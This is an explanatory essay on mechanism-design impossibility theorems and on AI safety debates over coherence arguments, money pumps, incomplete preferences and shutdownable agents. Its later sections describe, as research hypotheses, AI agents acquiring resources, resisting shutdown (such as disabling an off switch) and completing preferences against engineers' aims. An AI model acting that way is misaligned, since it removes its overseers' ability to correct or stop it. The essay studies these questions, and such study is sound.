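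Participation also has to be compulsory, because some traders expect to lose and would otherwise opt out. A buyer who places no value on the object never receives it but expects to pay 1/12, and a seller whose value is 1 never sells but also expects to lose 1/12.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that changing the payments cannot solve this. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent, each can lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Then no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can simultaneously ensure trade exactly when the buyer values the object more, give both parties a reason to take part whatever their values, and run without an outside subsidy.

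In the example, a buyer whose value rises slightly, by an amount *d*, could keep making her old report. She would get the object just as often for the same payment, and would be better off by *d* each time she got it. She will therefore report honestly only if her expected gain rises with her value at a rate equal to her chance of getting the object. When trade is efficient, a buyer with value *b* gets the object with probability *b*. If a buyer with *b* = 0 must not expect a loss, a buyer with value *b* must expect to gain at least *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they must gain at least 1/3, but efficient trade produces only 1/6 on average, so the smallest subsidy that would make it possible is 1/6.

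Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that the best mechanism for this example trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its expected benefit is

∫ x(1 − x) dx, from x = 1/4 to x = 1, which equals 9/64

where *x* is the difference between the two values. This is about 84% of the possible 1/6. The traders miss 7 in 16 of the deals that would benefit them both, but these are the deals with the least at stake.

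A familiar kind of bargaining achieves this result. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value *b* names 2*b*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *s* names 2*s*/3 + 1/4. A seller with a value of 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.483, so they trade, but a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers only about 0.417, which is too low.

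A cleverer bargaining procedure would not help. Given an equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their true values and then bargain for them exactly as they would have done. Honesty would be an equilibrium with the mediator, because anyone who gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by bargaining differently without one. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it means that a theorem about honest mechanisms also covers all the others.

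The assumption that values can lie anywhere in an interval is essential. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. A fixed price of 2 is then efficient, because the two agree to trade exactly when trade benefits them both.

In *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, Othman and Sandholm investigated how often such exceptions occur. They used automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for a mechanism that meets the designer's conditions for a given set of possible values. With large numbers of possible values, the impossibility seemed to hold generally. But when the values had a realistic structure, a mechanism that met all the conditions existed surprisingly often. When no such mechanism existed, the subsidy needed was relatively small.

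Adding participants can also make trade more efficient. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many economists have shown that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. When the expected benefit from trade is large, a buyer and a seller may also be able to trade efficiently if a third party with no private information absorbs the surpluses and deficits.

### Nash implementation

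A designer may know less about the participants than they know about one another, as when an outsider sets the rules for a small committee. In Nash implementation, which Eric Maskin pioneered, the participants know everyone's preferences but the designer does not. They play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own move. The designer wants a mechanism whose equilibria produce the outcomes that a given rule would select.

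*Irresolute mechanism design* (Korpela 2023) summarizes Maskin's finding that the rule has to be monotonic. If the rule picks x, it must still pick x after preferences change, as long as no one now ranks x below an option they previously ranked equal to or below x. Choosing the option with the most first places fails this test. Suppose three voters rank x first, two rank y > z > x, and two rank z > y > x. The rule picks x. If the last two voters come to prefer y to z, x has not fallen in anyone's ranking, but y now wins with four first places.

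With three or more participants, monotonicity is enough if the rule also accepts any option that all but one of them like best. In Maskin's mechanism, everyone announces the whole group's preferences, an option and a number. If they all agree, and the rule accepts that option for those preferences, it wins. If only one person disagrees, he can change the outcome only to an option that he likes no better, according to the preferences the others announced. He therefore gains nothing by disagreeing when those preferences are the true ones. If the disagreement is wider, whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome.

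This does not help much when voters may hold any ranking. A monotonic rule that picks a single winner is then also strategy-proof, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. A rule can avoid the theorem by accepting several winners, such as every option that is not unanimously worse than another. But that rule accepts even the option a dictator would choose, and when there are many equilibria, people may fail to settle on the same one.

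Korpela proposes that when a rule accepts every option, the mechanism need not have an equilibrium, since any outcome is acceptable to the designer. With three voters and three options, this makes it possible to implement a rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and accepts all three options if there is a cycle. The designer then has no prediction of how people will behave when there is a cycle.

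### Compromise under uncertainty

Voters usually know less about one another than Maskin's participants do. Börgers and Smith showed that voters can still improve on random dictatorship, whatever they believe, provided that nobody is certain to be the dictator. Their procedure lets the voters replace the random draw with a compromise if they all agree. A voter's best choice then depends on what she expects the draw to produce, so honesty involves more than naming a favourite.

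Suppose Ann gives a, d, c and b utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. She thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob's favourite is b and a 10% chance that it is d. Drawing one of their two ballots at random is worth 0.5 to her if his favourite is b and 0.9 if it is d, or 0.54 on average. If she expects Bob to accept c either way, she does better to accept it too and get 0.6.

But if Bob's favourite turns out to be d, Ann ends up with 0.6 when the draw would have been worth 0.9. Börgers and Smith proved that any procedure other than random dictatorship will sometimes leave someone worse off than random dictatorship would, given everyone's actual preferences. Their own procedure is never worse than random dictatorship for anyone, and is sometimes better, when judged by what voters believe when they vote. Their results cover models with finitely many possible combinations of preferences and beliefs, and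 they did not know whether the improvement would hold in larger models.

### When weaker assumptions gain little

In many settings with money, weakening the requirement from dominant strategies to Bayesian equilibrium changes less than one might expect. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2012) proves that for every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism there is a strategy-proof one that gives each person the same expected utility and produces the same expected total benefit. The result applies when utilities are linear and each person's private information is a single number that is independent of everyone else's and affects only their own utility.

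The buyer and seller from the earlier example meet these conditions. To make honesty a dominant strategy, an organizer can charge each of them a fee of 1/12. If the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, the buyer gets the object and pays the seller's reported value, while the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Both expect the same gains as under the Bayesian mechanism. The organizer always collects 1/6 in fees but pays out *b* − *s* on each trade. These amounts are equal on average, but if *b* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1, the organizer loses about 0.63. The advantage of the Bayesian mechanism is therefore that its budget balances every time instead of only on average.

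Gershkov and colleagues also give examples where the equivalence fails. A Bayesian mechanism can produce a higher total benefit than any strategy-proof one when one person's information affects another's utility, and it can raise more revenue when private information consists of several numbers.

Bayesian equilibrium itself makes a strong assumption, that people correctly anticipate how others will behave. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, found that for a broad class of solution concepts, a designer cannot achieve more by dropping this assumption. If the designer wants one definite outcome for each combination of preferences, and wants every predicted pattern of behaviour to lead to it, the outcomes must still be Bayesian incentive compatible. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem therefore still holds in these models. The exceptions include models in which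 people may fail to notice that they could gain by acting as if they had different preferences, but a designer might be reluctant to rely on this failure.

A designer can also avoid some impossibility results by accepting any of several outcomes. Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2025), in *Rationalizable Incentives*, assume only that each person makes a best response to some belief about what other reasonable people will do. Different people may hold different beliefs, so a designer who accepts any efficient outcome can use a different one to motivate each person. The paper shows that this makes efficient trade between a buyer and a seller possible, at least approximately, but the designer gives up control over which efficient outcome occurs.

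An even weaker assumption is that people avoid strictly dominated moves, which are worse than some other move whatever anyone else does. Tilman Börgers proved in 1995 that, under this assumption, a mechanism that uses no chance and gives each person finitely many moves can guarantee the intended outcome only for dictatorial rules. He left open whether lotteries would help, and Xiong (2025) proved in *Börgers’s Open Question Resolved* that they do not.

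This is true for a choice between two options even though majority voting is strategy-proof in that case. Voting for the worse option does no harm when the other votes have already decided the result, so it is not strictly dominated and the assumption is too weak to rule it out. Xiong found that lotteries do make non-dictatorial rules possible if people also work out which moves the others will avoid, then which further moves that makes unwise, and so on, but only if there are at least three outcomes.

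Relaxing a premise of an impossibility theorem thus tends to expose a narrower impossibility. Allowing lotteries, for example, replaced dictatorship with random dictatorship. The designer is often still better off, and in the best-understood cases economists can calculate the remaining loss exactly. For the buyer and seller, the loss is 5/192 of the object's highest possible value, or about 16% of the possible gains from trade.

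## From representation theorems to predictions about advanced AI

Economists used theorems about voting and trade to work out which rules are available to a designer. Some AI safety researchers instead use the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to predict how advanced AI agents will behave, whoever designs them. Their reasoning, called the coherence argument, is that agents who don't maximize expected utility can end up worse off by their own standards, and that advanced agents will avoid this.

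### The argument step by step

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in a 2007 talk on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007). Engineers build AI with many methods, such as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers, so it is not obvious why one model of behaviour should fit every system. He argued that a system able to improve itself will try to remove its irrationalities and vulnerabilities, and that this process leads all such systems to the same small class of designs. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) predicts that these systems will have drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

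Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) contains the best-known examples of these losses. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she likes apples at all, she made a mistake, no matter how much she likes oranges.

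A hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget is in a similar position. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives for less money by swapping. When no such swap is left, his choices will look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant. (Very large items that he can only buy whole complicate this a little.)

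Yudkowsky also found a way to take money from people with the Allais preferences, which violate independence. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. She will get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she will get $1 million if a switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to B, because that gives her a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back. If she had left the switch alone, she would have been one penny richer on heads and two pennies richer on tails.

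Put together, the argument has four steps:

- An agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility can end up with a dominated outcome, meaning one that is worse by its own preferences than another it could have had.
- Developers, competitors and the agents themselves will remove this weakness from advanced agents.
- Advanced agents will therefore act as if they were maximizing expected utility.
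- Such agents will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, because survival and resources help with most goals.

Yudkowsky accepts that full coherence would take far too much computation, so his version does not require it. He argues that if we can't see a powerful machine wasting what it values, it will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, even if it has subtler failings we can't detect. He offers this as a default assumption about advanced AI that may have exceptions.

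It is easy to confuse the claims that rationality requires the axioms, that AI agents will satisfy them, and that those agents will be dangerous. Philosophers who study money pumps, such as Gustafsson, are mostly interested in the first claim. The second also requires showing that training or self-modification will push agents toward the axioms, since people violate them and get by. The third requires a further argument about the agents' goals, because the axioms permit any goal.

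### What the cited theorems assume

Yudkowsky writes that his examples are not proofs and refers readers to a family of "coherence theorems" for the mathematics. He and others have cited six main results.

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion | Does it concern dominated choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Complete, transitive preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, plus independence and continuity | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | No |
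| Savage | Complete, transitive preferences over acts whose results depend on uncertain facts, plus further axioms | The agent acts as if it had both probabilities and utilities | No |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Complete, transitive preferences over propositions, including propositions about the agent's own acts, plus further axioms | The agent's ranking fits some probabilities and utilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent will buy or sell any bet at a price set by its degree of belief | The agent is open to a sure loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Yes, but only as a test of beliefs |
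| Cox | Degrees of belief are numbers that combine according to certain consistency rules | The numbers are probabilities, perhaps on a different scale | No |
| Complete class | Every option has a numerical payoff in every situation | The undominated options are the ones that maximize expected payoff for some set of probabilities | Yes |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Yudkowsky's example is someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone else offers her 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in return for one apple now. She values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. This gives her a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but no reason to have a preference between literacy and long life, or between any other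 two things she finds hard to compare.

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument for weighing utilities by probabilities. Suppose it will either rain or stay dry. Option A yields 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, option B yields 0 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and option C yields 1 either way. Neither A nor B beats C in both kinds of weather, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them yields 2 on average whatever the weather, so the coin toss dominates C. C is also never the best option, whatever the chance of rain. If that chance is *p*, A is worth 4*p* on average and B is worth 4(1 − *p*), and at least one of these is always 2 or more. If C yielded 3 instead, no mixture of A and B would dominate it, and it would be the best option whenever *p*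 was between 1/4 and 3/4. When there are finitely many options and situations, some mixture of the other options does better than a given option in every situation exactly when no assignment of probabilities to the situations makes that option best.

This example, however, assumed numerical payoffs. An agent that assigns such numbers already ranks every outcome against every other and values a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their payoffs. The theorem shows how such an agent should handle uncertainty about the weather, but not that an agent must have complete preferences.

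Thornley went through this list in 2023 and concluded that there are no coherence theorems. Thornley meant that no theorem establishes the argument's first step, that any agent we cannot represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated options. Thornley also objected that Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities ignores completeness. Avoiding losses like Alice's may keep an agent's preferences from running in a circle, but an agent with preferential gaps can meet that condition and still have no utility function.

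Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was an odd definition, since every theorem has assumptions and a plain-English summary need not list them all. Shah offered a small theorem as a counterexample. If an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall, then its preferences cannot be circular. Shah acknowledged that this theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Thornley accepted it as a theorem, but replied that it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Thornley later added that completeness is a major part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

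Some of this dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the website for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, also uses the term for theorems that map consistent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does. Predictions depend on whether it is reasonable to assume that advanced agents have complete preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that it is, because he thinks a money pump argument for completeness probably works when the aim is to predict behaviour.

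Bales finds a different gap, which concerns the continuity axiom. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. Each penny buys a reduction in risk that the agent wants, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its payments may seem excessive. Bales therefore thinks that even if money pumps support the other three axioms, anyone who uses the full theorem has to defend continuity in another way, perhaps as a simplification.

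### Preferences over cities and over journeys

Shah argued in 2018 that even if we grant all four axioms, we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. An example that Arbital credits to Omohundro illustrates this. An agent prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. It starts in San Jose and will pay for a taxi to whichever city it prefers to its current one. If each ride costs $20, after three rides it will be back in San Jose with $60 less, and it will start the same trip again.

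Suppose first that the agent's utility depends only on which city it is in and how much money it has. If it started with $100, its choices imply that

u(San Jose, $100) < u(San Francisco, $80) < u(Oakland, $60) < u(San Jose, $40)

No agent that likes money can have such a utility function, because it would have to prefer being in San Jose with $40 to being there with $100.

The agent could instead have preferences over trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible sequence of states and actions from the agent's start to its shutdown. If we give a utility of 1 to the trajectory the agent actually follows and 0 to all the others, it maximizes utility by riding in circles. Such behavior can make sense, since a tourist who wanted to see San Francisco and Oakland and then go home would take the same three taxis.

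The trick works for any agent. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the agent does, it gets the most utility available at every step. The formula applies equally well to a chess champion and to a robot lying on the floor and twitching. Bales gets the same result by attaching times to outcomes, so that being in Oakland at noon and being in Oakland at one o'clock are different outcomes.

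Restricting what the agent can care about gives the theorem some content, but the restriction needs a justification. If only the final city and the final bank balance count, the circular trip is a mistake. But many ordinary goals are not about final states. Someone who wants to win a race fairly, for example, cares about how she won the medal. The restriction may also not be enough, since an agent indifferent between all cities and all sums of money could take any route without violating an axiom.

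Shah agreed that nobody would set out to build a twitching robot. Developers want agents that win games and complete tasks, so they train them to bring about certain results, which is a good reason to expect agents that care about results. But the prediction then rests mostly on facts about developers and training, and much less on the theorem. One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between obeying the axioms and pursuing goals.

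### Will agents become more coherent?

Grace (2021) gives one account of that connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that an agent can look coherent from outside and still be in conflict with itself. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay and chat. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually.

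Her AI example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. We could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant's choices actually come from wanting to get a good membership and to save money, and it weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change.

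Grace describes three ways such a reason could have an effect: the agent might reform itself, its makers might correct it, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She also expects the resulting agent to look more goal-directed, meaning roughly that it behaves similarly across situations and accumulates resources. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from 10 to 15 blue ones will more likely settle on a price of 12 than come to value some elaborate sequence of purchases. It will then pursue much the same things as before with less waste. This claim is about probabilities, so the existence of a utility function for the twitching robot does not refute it.

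It is unclear how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that people have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the choices Allais described. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace for AI Impacts, gives conditions under which an agent would make itself coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention, and it must see them as a reason to become coherent.

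The last condition is not a formality. By its own preferences, the agent in the taxi gained more than $20 worth of improvement on every ride. It could conclude that going in circles is a fine way to spend $60. If it does want to stop, it must give up one of its three preferences, and each of them counts against the change. Bales makes this point about an agent that is designing a successor. Suppose the taxi agent builds one that prefers Oakland to San Jose and therefore never travels in circles. The successor will pay to leave San Jose for Oakland, and its maker, which prefers San Jose, will regard this as paying to make things worse. (Bales assumes that the maker cares where its successor ends up in the same way that it cares where it ends up itself.)

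But the agent also prefers having $100 in San Jose to having $40 there, so if it compares whole trips instead of single rides, it has a reason to stay at home. Which comparison it acts on depends on how it works, and the axioms don't determine this for an agent that does not yet obey them. The objection is also weaker against training than against self-modification, because a developer who has to pay for the taxis will want to correct the agent whether or not the agent minds the expense.

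Omohundro's version depends more on self-modification. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his argument, identifies one of its key assumptions as the claim that AI systems will try to re-express their goals as a utility function. Omohundro supported his model by citing people's desire for self-improvement. The critique replies that many people lack this desire and should count as evidence against the model.

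Even if developers do most of the correcting, Bales doubts they will make agents fully immune to exploitation, because it may not be worth the effort. A weakness does harm only if someone finds it and has the means and the wish to exploit it. Someone who wants to take advantage of an agent can often use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and the axioms protect against none of these. Instead of making the agent's preferences consistent, developers could spend the effort teaching it about finance. Maximizing expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world, although an approximation may be feasible.

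Bales adds evidence from existing institutions and animals. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people's preferences are more complicated, so more can go wrong. Bales does not consider this evidence decisive. A board's rivals can rarely offer it the exact series of trades that would exploit a cycle, whereas an adversary with a copy of an AI agent's code might be able to find such a series.

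He concludes that a weaker prediction still holds. Optimization will push agents some way toward maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that are common or where someone is likely to exploit the agents. An agent could therefore seem quite coherent in ordinary dealings with people and still have inconsistent or incomplete preferences about matters that rarely arise.

### From coherence to danger

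How dangerous a coherent agent would be depends on its utility function. Bales gives the example of an agent that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, at any time and in any place. Such an agent could win more games with more time and more computers, so it has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. An agent that cared only about winning today's game would also obey the axioms, but it would have much less reason to do either. Bales suggests that researchers may learn more by asking what goals training is likely to produce than by refining the case for expected utility.

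Violating an axiom also doesn't make an agent safe. The agent that circles between San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland has no utility function over cities and money, but in each city it prefers to be in another. If being shut down would stop it from taking the next taxi, it has a reason to disable its off switch.

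## Money pumps and agents with incomplete preferences

The taxi agent had circular preferences, so it wanted every ride it took. An agent whose preferences are merely incomplete is harder to exploit. Whether it can be exploited at all also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson assumes complete preferences in all the money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

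### The two-step money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the standard money pump against incomplete preferences in 1997. Suppose Nora owns a painting and a dealer offers her a piano for it. She has a preferential gap between the two, and even adding $20 to either one would not give her a preference. She also knows that if she takes the piano, the dealer will offer to return the painting in exchange for the piano and $10.

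| First choice | Second choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the painting | None | Painting (A) |
| Take the piano | Keep the piano | Piano (B) |
| Take the piano | Swap back and pay $10 | Painting, less $10 (A−) |

Nora prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Her preferences allow her to take the piano and then swap it back for the painting. If she does both, she ends up with the painting she started with and $10 less.

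Someone who was indifferent between the painting and the piano would refuse the second trade, because she would rather keep the piano than have the painting and $10 less.

This money pump is non-forcing, which means Nora's preferences allow the two trades but do not require them. She could keep the painting, or take the piano and keep it, without acting against any preference. If she tossed a coin at each step, she would lose the $10 one time in four. The taxi agent, by contrast, could have stayed at home only by turning down a ride it wanted.

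### A policy that blocks the pump

Thornley proposed in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once Nora has given up the painting, this policy forbids her to accept the painting minus $10, so she keeps the piano.

The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley proved that it never does if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can use backward induction, which means working out what it would choose later and taking that into account now.

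Suppose the agent can either take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the policy now conflicts with its preferences. The policy must forbid one option, say Y, because X is better than Y. The agent must also prefer Y to Z, the only option left.
2. The agent then prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity it prefers X to Z.
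3. Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X and never reached the second choice.

The same reasoning works when the second choice has more options. At least one must be no worse than X, or the agent would have taken X. Let M be a permitted option such that the agent prefers no other permitted option to it. The agent can't prefer a forbidden option to M either. If it did, it would prefer X to that option and that option to M, and therefore X to M, so the policy would have forbidden M.

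An agent that doesn't know in advance which options it will have may be unable to follow the policy. It might give up X for Y, find that Y is no longer available, and have to choose between two options that are both worse than X. An agent with complete preferences could have the same bad luck, so the loss doesn't show that gaps in the agent's preferences caused it.

### Sunk costs and a stronger pump

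Gustafsson holds that a rational choice depends only on the options that are still available. Once Nora has the piano, she can no longer get the painting for free. That lost chance is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to refuse the second trade.

Gustafsson concludes that her mistake was to take the piano. Doing so risked leaving her with the painting and $10 less, and could not get her anything she preferred to the painting. A cautious agent would have kept the painting. He thinks this holds even if she is certain she would keep the piano.

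Caution stops the two-step pump, but Gustafsson constructs another that exploits it. In Nora's case, the dealer would make up to four offers, and the bargaining would end as soon as she accepted one:

1. Keep the painting and pay $10.
2. Keep the painting and pay $20.
3. Swap the painting for the piano.
4. Swap the painting for the piano and pay $10.

If Nora refuses all four offers, she keeps the painting and pays nothing. But suppose she reasons backward from offer 4, which she might accept, since she has no preference between the painting and the piano less $10. Caution then requires her to accept offer 3, because refusing it could leave her with the piano less $10 and could not get her anything she prefers to the piano. At offer 2, she is in effect choosing between the piano and the painting less $20, and she might choose either. So caution requires her to accept offer 1 and pay $10,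 because refusing it could lead her to pay $20 later. Given Gustafsson's principles, this pump is forcing.

Thornley's policy blocks part of the money pump. If Nora has refused offer 1, the policy forbids her from accepting offer 2, and if she has refused offer 3, it forbids her from accepting offer 4. But it allows her to accept offer 1, which she might do if she expects to end up with the piano otherwise. To avoid the loss, she also has to look ahead and see that refusing every offer is better than paying $10.

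### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen called making a plan and sticking to it "resolute choice". Nora can plan to refuse all four offers and then do so. Gustafsson considers resolute choice irrational because it lets a choice depend on past events.

That objection is more serious for some agents than for others. If the taxi agent plans to stop in Oakland, it will have to turn down a ride to San Jose that it wants, even at $20. Nora never has to turn down an option she prefers, because her plan only settles choices between options when she prefers neither.

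Thornley (2025) replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that engineers need not care whether resolute choice is irrational in Gustafsson's sense. They need it to be possible, which it clearly is, and they need to be able to train agents to do it. Whether they can train agents to do it is an empirical question that no argument about rationality can settle. But an agent that already sticks to its plans has little reason to stop, since stopping would expose it to the losses that its plans prevent.

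### Markets with incomplete preferences

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2019 that some systems with incomplete preferences are hard to exploit because they keep what they have. His main example was a market. Traders exchange goods only when everyone involved gains, so a market will not move between two allocations that favour different traders. Where it ends up depends on where it starts, and no single utility function describes its choices. Still, nobody can drain money from it through a series of bad trades, because each trader refuses them.

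Wentworth suggested that we could view any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member maximizes its own utility and can veto any change.

If Nora followed the same rule, she would keep her painting and never lose the $10. But suppose the dealer, after swapping the painting for the piano, would have offered to swap them back and pay her $10. Nora would refuse the first trade and end up with only the painting, when she could have had the painting and $10. Wentworth says Nate Soares persuaded him that this is a general problem, and that a committee would gain by changing its own rules.

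### Completing preferences by contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate the problem by imagining that the two of them have to share a pizza. They assign these utilities to three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. If each can veto a trade, they will never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

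They could sign a contract in which each gives up a veto, but whether this helps both depends on which offers they expect. Suppose that on 20% of evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy for it. On the other 80%, they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers them pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
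| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives his up, David has a 1/4 chance of losing his | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

David would lose if both men gave up their vetoes, because the trade he dislikes comes up four times as often as the trade he likes. They can solve this with a random draw when they sign. If David has a 1/4 chance of losing his veto, the average share of anchovy pizzas stays at 80% and pepperoni in effect replaces all the mushroom pizzas, so both men gain 0.2.

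A utility function can describe the pair after the draw. If David loses his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they rank both anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom and never swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy, so we can give the two toppings equal utilities.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works generally. Suppose a system prefers X to Y and has no preference between Z and either of them. If the relevant trades can all occur, a suitable random draw will shift probability from Y to X without changing the probability of Z. They conclude that such systems have an incentive to complete their preferences. If they are right, engineers who want to use gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it shutdownable will need a way to stop the agent from filling those gaps.

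The argument has several weak points, most of which its authors acknowledge. John and David must agree about which offers are likely. They also ignore later offers when they trade but plan for them when they sign the contract, which is odd, though a designer or a training process could supply the foresight instead. Bargaining can also fail if the two don't know each other's utilities. They might then miss worthwhile deals, as buyers and sellers do in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, though this may be less of a problem for parts of the same program.

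### Planning instead of vetoing

Thornley replied that the problem is the veto rule. An agent with incomplete preferences could instead compare whole sequences of trades. Under what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, it would reject a sequence if another was at least as good according to all of its utility functions and better according to at least one, and would choose arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they will not keep the mushroom pizza, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They will end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, and no contract would be better for both of them.

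The same idea applies to the evenings in the table if the pair chooses a plan for both kinds of evening in advance. They would reject a plan to veto everything, since the randomized agreement is better for both. Many plans would remain, namely all those in which at least one of them always gives up his veto.

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley's answer is that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that Nora, if she takes the piano, has some chance of being able to swap it for the painting plus $10. One might think that she should always take it, since the result might be better than the painting and would otherwise be something she doesn't consider worse. But this principle leads to circular preferences, as four options that depend on a coin toss show:

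| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Piano | Piano |
| 2 | Piano less $10 | Painting plus $10 |
| 3 | Painting | Painting |
| 4 | Painting less $10 | Piano plus $10 |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, and on tails Nora has no preference between them. So under the principle, she should prefer option 1. By the same reasoning, she should prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. An agent with gaps in its preferences has good reason to reject this principle, but it will then sometimes miss an available improvement. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents another puzzle about incomplete preferences under uncertainty, and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

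Thornley also argued that missed gains will not lead an agent to change itself. If the agent foresees a better sequence of trades, it can follow that sequence without completing its preferences. If it doesn't, it is unaware of the loss and has no reason to react, though a developer might notice the loss.

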